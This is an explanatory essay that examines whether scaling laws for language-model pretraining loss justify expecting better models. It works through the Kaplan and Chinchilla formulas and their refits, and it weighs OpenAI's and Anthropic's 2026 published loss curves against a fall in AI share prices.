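# Do scaling laws justify expecting better AI models, and what do share prices add?

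## The question and what a scaling law says

Scaling laws describe how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improve with more training. As developers use more computing power and more text, a model's average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve that a short formula can describe. The researchers who drew the best-known early curves concluded that larger models would continue to perform better. Does that inference hold, and do the share prices of AI companies add anything to the answer? In the week that ended on Friday 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with technology companies, had its worst week since March 2020 because of worries about the returns on AI investment, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears*. That Sunday, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*,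 which includes a plot showing the prediction error of its models dropping more steeply in 2026 than before.

The two events don't contradict each other. Investors were pricing future profits, while OpenAI was reporting how well its models predict a test text, and a model can get better at that without anyone earning enough from it. Weighing the two kinds of evidence requires knowing what a scaling law is, which is narrower than the word "law" suggests.

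### Loss, pretraining and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making a model. A program feeds the model an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make those tokens slightly more probable. Later stages turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant. The dispute about scaling is mainly about frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date.

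Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions over a large test text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error on that token is −ln p. The error is zero if p was 1, 0.69 if p was 0.5, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about seven.

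No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The irreducible loss is what would remain even for a perfect predictor, and the reducible loss is the rest, which scaling can shrink. Nobody can measure the irreducible loss directly. OpenAI lists it among the unknowns of the metric, and researchers have to infer it from how the loss curve flattens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a transformer, the standard design for language models, it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads during training. This estimate is accurate to within a few percent. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and calculating the correction afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a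 total of about six.

### Two laws and two pieces of advice

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as the other inputs were plentiful. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and the fitted exponent for compute, 0.050, implies a cut of about 11% for ten times the compute. The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered little by comparison, and a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

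Kaplan and colleagues also used these curves to work out how a laboratory should divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the budget should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links this recommendation to the development of models as large as OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on 270 to 300 billion tokens each.

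Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gave different advice. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways. First, they trained each of several model sizes for four different lengths and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted one formula to all the results. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for how the best model size grows with compute, well below Kaplan's 0.73. These results imply that parameters and training text should grow in about equal proportion, and they led to the rule of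 thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the result with a large training run. Using the same amount of compute as Gopher, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a large range of tasks. The formula is now named after Chinchilla.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Kaplan's partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes a training program's adjustments smaller as a run goes on. Kaplan's team used a schedule of the same length for all its models, so its losses for short training came from the middle of long runs, before the adjustments had become small. Those losses were too high, which made short training look worse than it is and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of Kaplan's models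 were also very small, with under 100 million parameters. The curve of best loss against compute bends slightly, so a line fitted to small models has a different slope from one fitted to large models.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers. The table is negligible in a giant model, but by the paper's formula a model with about 10 million other parameters has about as many in its embeddings. The paper starts from the Chinchilla formula, simulates 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes, counts their parameters in Kaplan's way, and recovers an exponent close to 0.73. One underlying curve can thus produce both pieces of advice. This agreement between two apparently conflicting studies supports the idea that the curve is real, but the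 episode also shows the risk of extrapolating. An exponent that described small models well gave poor guidance for large ones, and on Hoffmann's estimate Gopher was four times too big for its compute budget.

### A worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss after pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model, because even the best transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^b is the penalty for finite training, since the model sees only D tokens and takes a limited number of steps. The constants A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. The compute law of Kaplan's team had no E, so its predicted loss would eventually fall to zero. The team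 acknowledged that the trend must level off before reaching zero.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty for size is 0.083 and the penalty for data is 0.163, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies compute by a hundred. The size penalty then falls to 0.038, the data penalty to 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81.

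The hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by a little over 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81, which looks like a small improvement for so much compute. But it also halves the reducible loss, from 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would halve the reducible loss again, to 0.06, and bring the total to about 1.75. Each step therefore takes a hundred times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by half as much. The formula has no variable for usefulness, so we cannot tell from it whether a drop from 1.94 to 1.81 makes any difference to a person using the model.

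The answer also depends on how the formula is fitted. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI did not have Hoffmann's data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) they recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts. Fitting the same formula to these runs gave different constants of E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They also found that Hoffmann's confidence intervals were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had caused the problem by averaging the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's other two methods supported 20. The new constants also give about 20.

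| | Published constants | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss at 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Reducible loss, before and after | 0.25 to 0.12 | 0.16 to 0.07 |
| Share of reducible loss that remains | 50% | 44% |

The loss falls in both fits, and at similar rates relative to the reducible loss that remains, but the fits differ on how much remains. The published constants predict a loss of 1.814 for the larger model, which is below the refit's floor of 1.817, the lowest loss that any model could reach. This difference is within the margin of error, since the refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03. But 0.03 is about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the refit, so these data don't establish how near the models are to the floor.

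The rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens holds up better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs listed beside them. When they refitted the formula under three readings of the counts, the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. When they multiplied every count by a constant, the best ratio changed but still stayed constant as compute grew. Adding a constant to every count did more harm, because it made the best ratio change with compute and moved the estimated floor to values between 1.565 and 1.897.

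None of these figures carries over to another test text. The fitted constants depend on the vocabulary and on how a developer splits text into tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues noted of their own. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its November figures on held-out material from its internal codebase. Code and ordinary prose have different floors, so OpenAI's figures below 0.8 do not mean that it has gone below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 or 1.82.

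For Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula with its published constants predicts a loss of 1.99, against 1.94 for Chinchilla on about the same compute. A model of 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have the same predicted loss as Gopher with roughly 30% of the compute. The better allocation therefore had the same effect as tripling the hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a general expression for the gain from replacing Kaplan's allocation with Chinchilla's, stated as a multiplier on compute. Researchers treat other improvements in method the same way. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date, so one number covers both more chips and better use of them.

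### A law with a condition attached

The formula gives the loss for a model of a certain size trained on a certain amount of text, but not when or whether anyone will build that model. A forecast also needs an estimate of how fast compute will grow, and it can fail because that estimate is wrong even if the formula is right. By the published constants, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss. That takes a little over three years if compute grows fourfold a year, and more than six and a half years if it only doubles each year. If developers stop enlarging their training runs and find no better methods, the loss stays where it is, though the scaling law still holds.

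The trend in the size of training runs broke in 2025. Earlier GPT releases had each used about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimated that it used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A model trained on less compute doesn't test what more compute would do, so GPT-5 didn't confirm headlines that scaling was dead, though some thought it did. Josh You of Epoch AI offered a practical explanation for the change. OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year, and a run of 10^27 operations would have tied up at least 200,000 of them for months, while the company needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

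GPT-4.5 is the more awkward case for believers in scaling. It was a very large pretrained model, and You thinks OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. This is evidence that a big investment in pretraining need not produce the better product. But this case isn't evidence against the fitted curve either, since nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model's loss matched the curve.

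The opposite mistake is to treat a trend as a law. OpenAI's November plot shows the losses of successive models, each developed with a different budget and different methods. OpenAI attributes the steep part of the plot mostly to long-term research and investments in compute. The slope therefore shows the company's progress over time, and calculating a scaling exponent from it would require knowing how much effective compute went into each model.

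### Beyond the fitted range

After the floor is subtracted, a power law becomes a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another, and concludes that a scaling law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. This matters because people are tempted to extend a straight line.

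A scaling law permits confident prediction within the range of its data, and the record for some distance beyond that range is encouraging. The largest of the nine budgets Hoffmann's team compared was 3 × 10^21 operations. Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much and still performed as the team had hoped. That success confirmed the advice about model size more directly than any exact value of the loss. A run of 10^27 operations would be 1,700 times larger than Chinchilla's, and the effect of a small error in an exponent grows with the distance extrapolated. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, as Hoffmann's paper did, inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

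Kaplan's team estimated where its own laws would fail. If developers followed its advice, the training text would grow only as compute to the power of about 0.26. Under the data law, the loss could then fall no faster than compute to the power −0.03, but under the compute law it would fall as compute to the power −0.05. The two curves would eventually cross, and beyond that point the compute law gave losses lower than the available text could support. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at around 8.6 × 10^23 operations and a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. They speculated that it might be where a model has extracted all the reliable information from written language.

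Chinchilla's training run used about two thirds of that amount of compute, but by then there was no longer a reason to expect a break there. If the amount of text grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann's advice requires, Kaplan's exponent implies that the data-limited loss falls as compute to the power −0.0475. The two lines are then almost parallel, and the contradiction almost disappears. The predicted limit had depended on a recommendation about how to divide compute between model size and text. Other predicted limits may not disappear in the same way, and Hoffmann's advice has a limit of its own because it requires far more text, and the supply of text is finite.

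Hoffmann's team also noticed that its frontier curved, since lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the points had different slopes, but left the matter to future work. *Skaling* (2026) questions the shape of the formula. In the Chinchilla version, the two penalties are added together, so an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. *Skaling* raises the sum of the penalties to a further power, so the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model, as it does in Kaplan's formula. The best ratio of text to parameters under *Skaling*'s formula moves further from Chinchilla's as compute grows, and the two differ a hundredfold at the scale of frontier models.

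Getting the ratio wrong does limited damage. Under the refitted constants, a run with Chinchilla's compute and a ratio wrong by a factor of 100 would end with a loss of about 2.03, when 1.97 was possible. With the right ratio, less than a fifth of the compute would have reached the same 2.03. Such an error wastes most of the money and leaves the developer with a worse model than the budget allowed, but more compute still lowers the loss. Forecasts would be much further off if the loss flattened well above the old estimate of its floor, and neither Hoffmann's curvature nor the disagreement over ratios shows that it does.

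Confidence in a long extrapolation would be easier to justify if we could explain why the power law holds. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes the mainstream explanation, which is that the power law comes from the data. Language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rare ones. For example, under Zipf's law the hundredth most common word appears roughly a hundredth as often as the most common. Suppose that the k-th most common pattern in text has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+s), and that a model learns the common patterns before the rare ones. Once it has learned the first n, its remaining errors come from the patterns after n, whose total frequency is proportional to n^−s. If the number of patterns a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameter count N, its reducible loss falls as N^−s, which is a power law. With s = 0.34, this is the size penalty in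 Hoffmann's formula.

On this account, the line stays straight as long as the tail keeps its shape and the training text contains enough examples of the rare patterns. It could bend where either condition fails. The account is plausible, but it claims more than tests have confirmed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions how well the artificial problems theorists rely on represent natural language. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues went further than most in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). They measured how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context. From these two statistics, with no adjustable parameters, they predicted the exponent for data, and it matched the one they measured by training GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style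 models. They tested this on two datasets, TinyStories and WikiText, which are tiny compared with the training corpus of a frontier model.

A competing explanation attributes scaling laws to the internal workings of the network. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, built a toy model that stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. When the overlap is strong, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the network's width for a wide range of feature frequencies. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), also using toy models, derives an exponent of one third for training data from the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. The exponents in the Besiroglu refit, 0.348 and 0.366, are within two standard errors of one third. This gives the result some support, but only weak support,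 because both numbers come from one reconstructed data set.

Which explanation is right matters in practice. If the exponents come from the data, training on different text could make the curve steeper or shallower, but if they come from the network, better text and better designs would lower the curve without changing its slope. According to *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law*, the origins of the laws and their future course are still debated. For now, the main reason to extend the line is that it has already stayed nearly straight over many orders of magnitude. This is a reasonable inductive argument, though it is weaker for the next factor of a thousand than for the next factor of ten.

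### The argument in three premises

The step from scaling laws to the expectation of better models needs more than the laws. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Loss keeps falling as effective compute grows.
2. Effective compute keeps growing.
3. Lower loss brings new capability, that is, new ability at tasks.

Together, these premises imply that the most capable models will keep improving. The experiments by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams provide evidence about how loss falls, but almost none about whether compute will grow, which depends on chips, electricity, text, money and research. They provide a little evidence about capability. Chinchilla had a lower predicted loss than Gopher and also did better on tests, but Kaplan and colleagues left open whether gains in loss would carry over to relevant language tasks, and thought that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes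 in what models can do. OpenAI takes a similar view in hindsight, that nobody could have predicted the particular losses at which its models gained their abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

The premises are together sufficient for the conclusion, but not necessary. Models can also improve without any change in the pretraining loss, for example by reasoning step by step before answering, which OpenAI itself counts as a drastic gain in capability. If one premise failed, we would lose this reason for expecting better models, but it would not follow that progress must stop. A fall in share prices bears most directly on the premise that compute will grow, because investors supply part of the money for data centres. The relation between compute and loss does not depend on what AI companies are worth.

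## Whether pretraining loss at the frontier is still falling

The idea that scaling had stopped working reached the general press in November 2024, when no leading developer had published figures that could test it. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, outperformed earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations, and that Anthropic was behind schedule with its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, compared these reports with the companies' public releases. For about a year, the companies had released small models that did surprisingly well, but no large ones that were dramatically better. For example, Google's mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro roughly matched the older and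 larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

These reports described disappointment, but a company can be disappointed with a model whose loss is exactly what the formula predicted. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different account of the missing Opus, writing that Anthropic had finished the model, that it had scaled as expected, and that Anthropic preferred to use it to produce training material for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's prices make this believable. According to Understanding AI, it charged $75 per million output tokens for the earlier Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a company that can move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one has little reason to sell the large one.

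Big training runs also go wrong for reasons unrelated to scaling. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel passes on several examples he heard from someone he doesn't name. One is a rounding fault that apparently slowed the original training of GPT-4. The program added up many small numbers in a format with few digits, and once the total was large enough, further additions were rounded away. Patel's source expected new faults like this at every new scale. The stories are second-hand, but if they are even roughly right, a single disappointing run is weak evidence that a scaling law has failed.

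Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start his own company, gave the sceptical claim much of its authority. He told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, and a month later he told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. But after an interview in November 2025, in which he said that the field was returning to an age of research, he added that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, though something important would still be missing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain, in a remark from the Bloomberg report that Willison (2024) reproduces.

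OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the model was giant and expensive and would not excel on benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher with early access, estimated that it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. He found everything slightly better, but in ways that were hard to point to. Many readers thought this confirmed the reports from the previous autumn.

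Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who had led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the most general case in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small recent models routinely beat much larger old ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperforms Falcon, which is a year older and has 180 billion parameters. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters, because Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. But Falcon still used about five times as much compute, by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens.

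This is good evidence that compute does not determine quality across different years and methods. That is consistent with scaling laws, which compare models that one team trains by one method. A newer team with better data and a better recipe is on a different, lower loss curve. Hooker's comparisons do undermine the cruder belief that one can rank models or forecast progress by counting chips.

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, attributed its gains to improvements in both pretraining and post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. He described the pretraining gain over Gemini 2.5 as drastic and said he saw no walls ahead. Google published no pretraining losses to support the claim, so it carries about as much weight as the anonymous reports of disappointment in 2024.

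### Fourteen models on one test

OpenAI's post of 22 November 2026 gives the loss of 13 released models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one internal model. The loss is measured on OpenAI's held-out code. This code is a fixed snapshot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so changes in how OpenAI's staff write code, or in how much of it AI writes, can't alter the test from one model to the next.

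OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce what the company calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, gives more exact values for later models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the same numbers for the models from 2024 and 2025.

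| Model | Year | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model | 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, as a geometric average over the whole text. For the internal model, this figure is 48%.

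The series has a long flat part. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 at the beginning of 2026. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an analysis two days after OpenAI's post in which it fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line, which ends in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year on the second, about seven times as fast. 凤凰网 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

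The contrast between the two lines doesn't depend on where the break is placed, although choosing the break after seeing the 14 points tends to exaggerate it. The loss fell by less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3, then by about 0.14 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The second line covers only nine months, so its exact slope is much less certain than its direction, and the fit doesn't show whether the fast decline will last.

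OpenAI attributes the acceleration to long-term research and compute and, to a smaller extent, to automation of its own research. It says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. A burst of new data centres can produce one steep year and then a return to the old rate, while automated research might sustain or increase the rate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote the post, thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. He reasons by analogy with mathematics, where the results came suddenly once a model was good enough. He concedes that deep learning research depends more on experiments, which take time and chips even if the ideas come quickly.

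### Could the drop be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, suspects that the measurement produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz, who reports the concern, doubts this but says it is possible. It could have happened in several ways, which don't all have the same effect.

One is a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4 to one of about 200,000 in GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the plot corrects for this. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the file as well as before then has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. If the plot doesn't correct for this, its flat part understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change could not have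 produced the drop in 2026, because a new tokenizer would have to cut the code into about 18% more tokens to do that.

Microsoft has provided some evidence against such a change. With OpenAI's permission, it scored its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same test text and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the two companies use the same tokenizer and the numbers are directly comparable. To compare models from other developers, he suggested bits per byte, which removes the tokenizer's effect by dividing the total error by the file's length in bytes instead of the number of tokens.

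OpenAI held the snapshot out of training, but its newer models could have trained on later versions of the same programs, or on other code by the same people, and learned the company's coding habits. This familiarity is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because Microsoft's model scored well below GPT-4.5 and presumably did not train on OpenAI's private code. However, both companies reported their own figures, and no outsider has checked either one.

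According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that the sample is small. This makes each model's average noisy, but the differences between models are more reliable, because all the models were tested on the same text and an unusually easy or hard passage affects them similarly. For anyone who wants to generalise to other kinds of text, a worse problem is that the sample comes from one company's code.

A third possibility, which is harder to dismiss, is that OpenAI raised the share of code in its training text in 2026. That would make loss on code fall faster than loss on prose, and all the figures are for code. Developers have had strong commercial reasons to train on more of it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the proportion of code as an example of the unglamorous decisions that may improve pretraining. OpenAI says that performance on code is a poor guide to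 the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what it trained them on, and that it chose its codebase because it relies most on those numbers today. Microsoft's score doesn't rule this explanation out, because Microsoft may also have raised its share of code. A second series of losses, measured on ordinary prose, would settle the matter, and OpenAI could compute one quickly. For now, we know that loss on code has fallen steeply, but can only suspect that loss on other text has fallen too.

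### Loss against date and loss against compute

The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart shows dates rather than training compute. Two developers whose models lie on the same scaling curve would therefore produce very different charts if one enlarged its training runs every year and the other waited three years to do so. Raschka thinks the chart supports his view that pretraining never plateaued, but he still asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

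Without that plot, two explanations fit the flat part. OpenAI may have spent much more compute on pretraining between 2023 and 2025 with almost no improvement in loss. That would mean the scaling law failed at the frontier, and it would seriously weaken the premise that loss keeps falling as effective compute grows. Alternatively, OpenAI may have spent its additional compute elsewhere, mainly on teaching models to reason. The loss of its pretrained models would then have stayed flat because their effective compute grew little, which is consistent with the premise.

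The compute estimates support the second explanation. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so it was not an attempt to move further along the curve. Epoch explained in September 2025 that OpenAI could gain more from extra post-training on a smaller model than from another giant pretraining run. It expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again. The loss started to fall in 2026, and OpenAI attributes part of the fall to compute. This is consistent with Epoch's expectation but doesn't confirm it, since OpenAI has not said how much compute went into GPT-6.

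GPT-4o and o1 both had losses of about 0.904, and o3 had a loss of 0.902. Independent pretraining runs would be unlikely to agree so closely. OpenAI probably built all three on the same pretrained model, or on close relatives of it, and then trained them differently. If so, much of the flat part of the chart is one result repeated, and its 14 releases provide fewer than 14 separate tests of pretraining.

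GPT-4.5 is the only model in this period that clearly used more pretraining compute, and its loss of 0.876 was lower than that of any model released around the same time, including the later o3. So more compute did lower the loss. The remaining question is whether the loss fell by as much as a scaling law would predict.

The published scaling laws allow a rough check. Under the Kaplan team's compute law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, which would have taken GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.81. Under the Chinchilla formula, the same increase leaves about 71% of the reducible loss, which would give 0.82 if the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.6. GPT-4.5's actual loss is well above both. The Chinchilla formula would fit if the irreducible loss were about 0.79, but OpenAI's models have since gone below that. Two more years of research on methods should also have lowered GPT-4.5's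 loss further.

So the disappointment about Orion may have had some basis in its loss. But the calculation is uncertain, because it applies exponents measured on general text to code and assumes that Karpathy's factor of ten is accurate. The change of tokenizer could account for much of the gap. If the newer tokenizer cuts the code into 7% fewer tokens, then GPT-4.5's 0.876 corresponds to about 0.81 in GPT-4's units, which is what Kaplan's law predicts. A fault in the training run could also explain the gap. GPT-4.5 is the best evidence in the series for the sceptics, and OpenAI could strengthen or remove that evidence by publishing both models' compute and their losses in bits per byte.

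Whatever went wrong with GPT-4.5, the later models show that loss still had room to fall when it flattened, at least on OpenAI's code. The internal model's loss is 0.17 below the level at which GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had seemed stuck. In 2025 it was reasonable to wonder whether models had almost reached the irreducible loss.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve, so the evidence no longer comes only from OpenAI's test. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) presents the curve as a reply to OpenAI's and calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The two companies use different test data and units, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*,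 reports Kaplan's warning that one can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

Anthropic's curve has a similar shape. 凤凰网 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and 0.279 for three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025. The three Sonnet versions form a flat part of the curve, and again they may share a pretrained base. In 2026 the loss was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April, 0.243 for Opus 5.5 in September, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Three internal models from August, September and November had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

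Anthropic's acceleration is milder than OpenAI's. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to the last of the three Sonnets. From Mythos Preview to the November model, it fell by about 0.043 a year, a little more than twice as fast. Much of this acceleration depends on the unreleased models. Between Mythos Preview and Opus 5.5, loss fell by only about 0.017 a year, no faster than before, though these may be models of different sizes. Anthropic's figures are therefore good evidence that loss is still falling, but weaker evidence that it is falling several times faster.

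Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 study and co-founded Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. Willison (2025) records that in early 2025 Anthropic had also described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as below 10^26 operations, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, and had said that future models would be much bigger. Some of the 2026 models may have been much bigger, but most stayed below 10^26 operations, and the loss still fell from 0.279 to below 0.25. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, and argues that this progress has made a training run's compute a much worse indicator of a model's strength than its loss. He even thinks that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in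 one run.

Hooker could cite this in her favour, since better methods, rather than larger runs, seem to account for most of the improvement. This is less of a problem for the first premise than it looks, because the premise concerns effective compute, which includes better methods. But researchers usually measure the value of a new method by estimating how much more compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. If they then observe that loss falls as effective compute grows, they have learned nothing, because they used the fall in loss to calculate the growth.

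The premise is meaningful only if someone measures the two things separately. A laboratory can do this by training a series of small models of increasing size with one fixed method, fitting a curve to their losses, using it to predict the loss of a much larger model, and then training that model. Chinchilla was a public test of roughly this kind in 2022. Frontier developers very probably run such tests before every large training run, and Kaplan's remark about forecasting implies that they work. None of them has published its predictions alongside the results for a recent model. The public evidence therefore shows that loss is falling at the frontier, but not whether it matches the developers' predictions.

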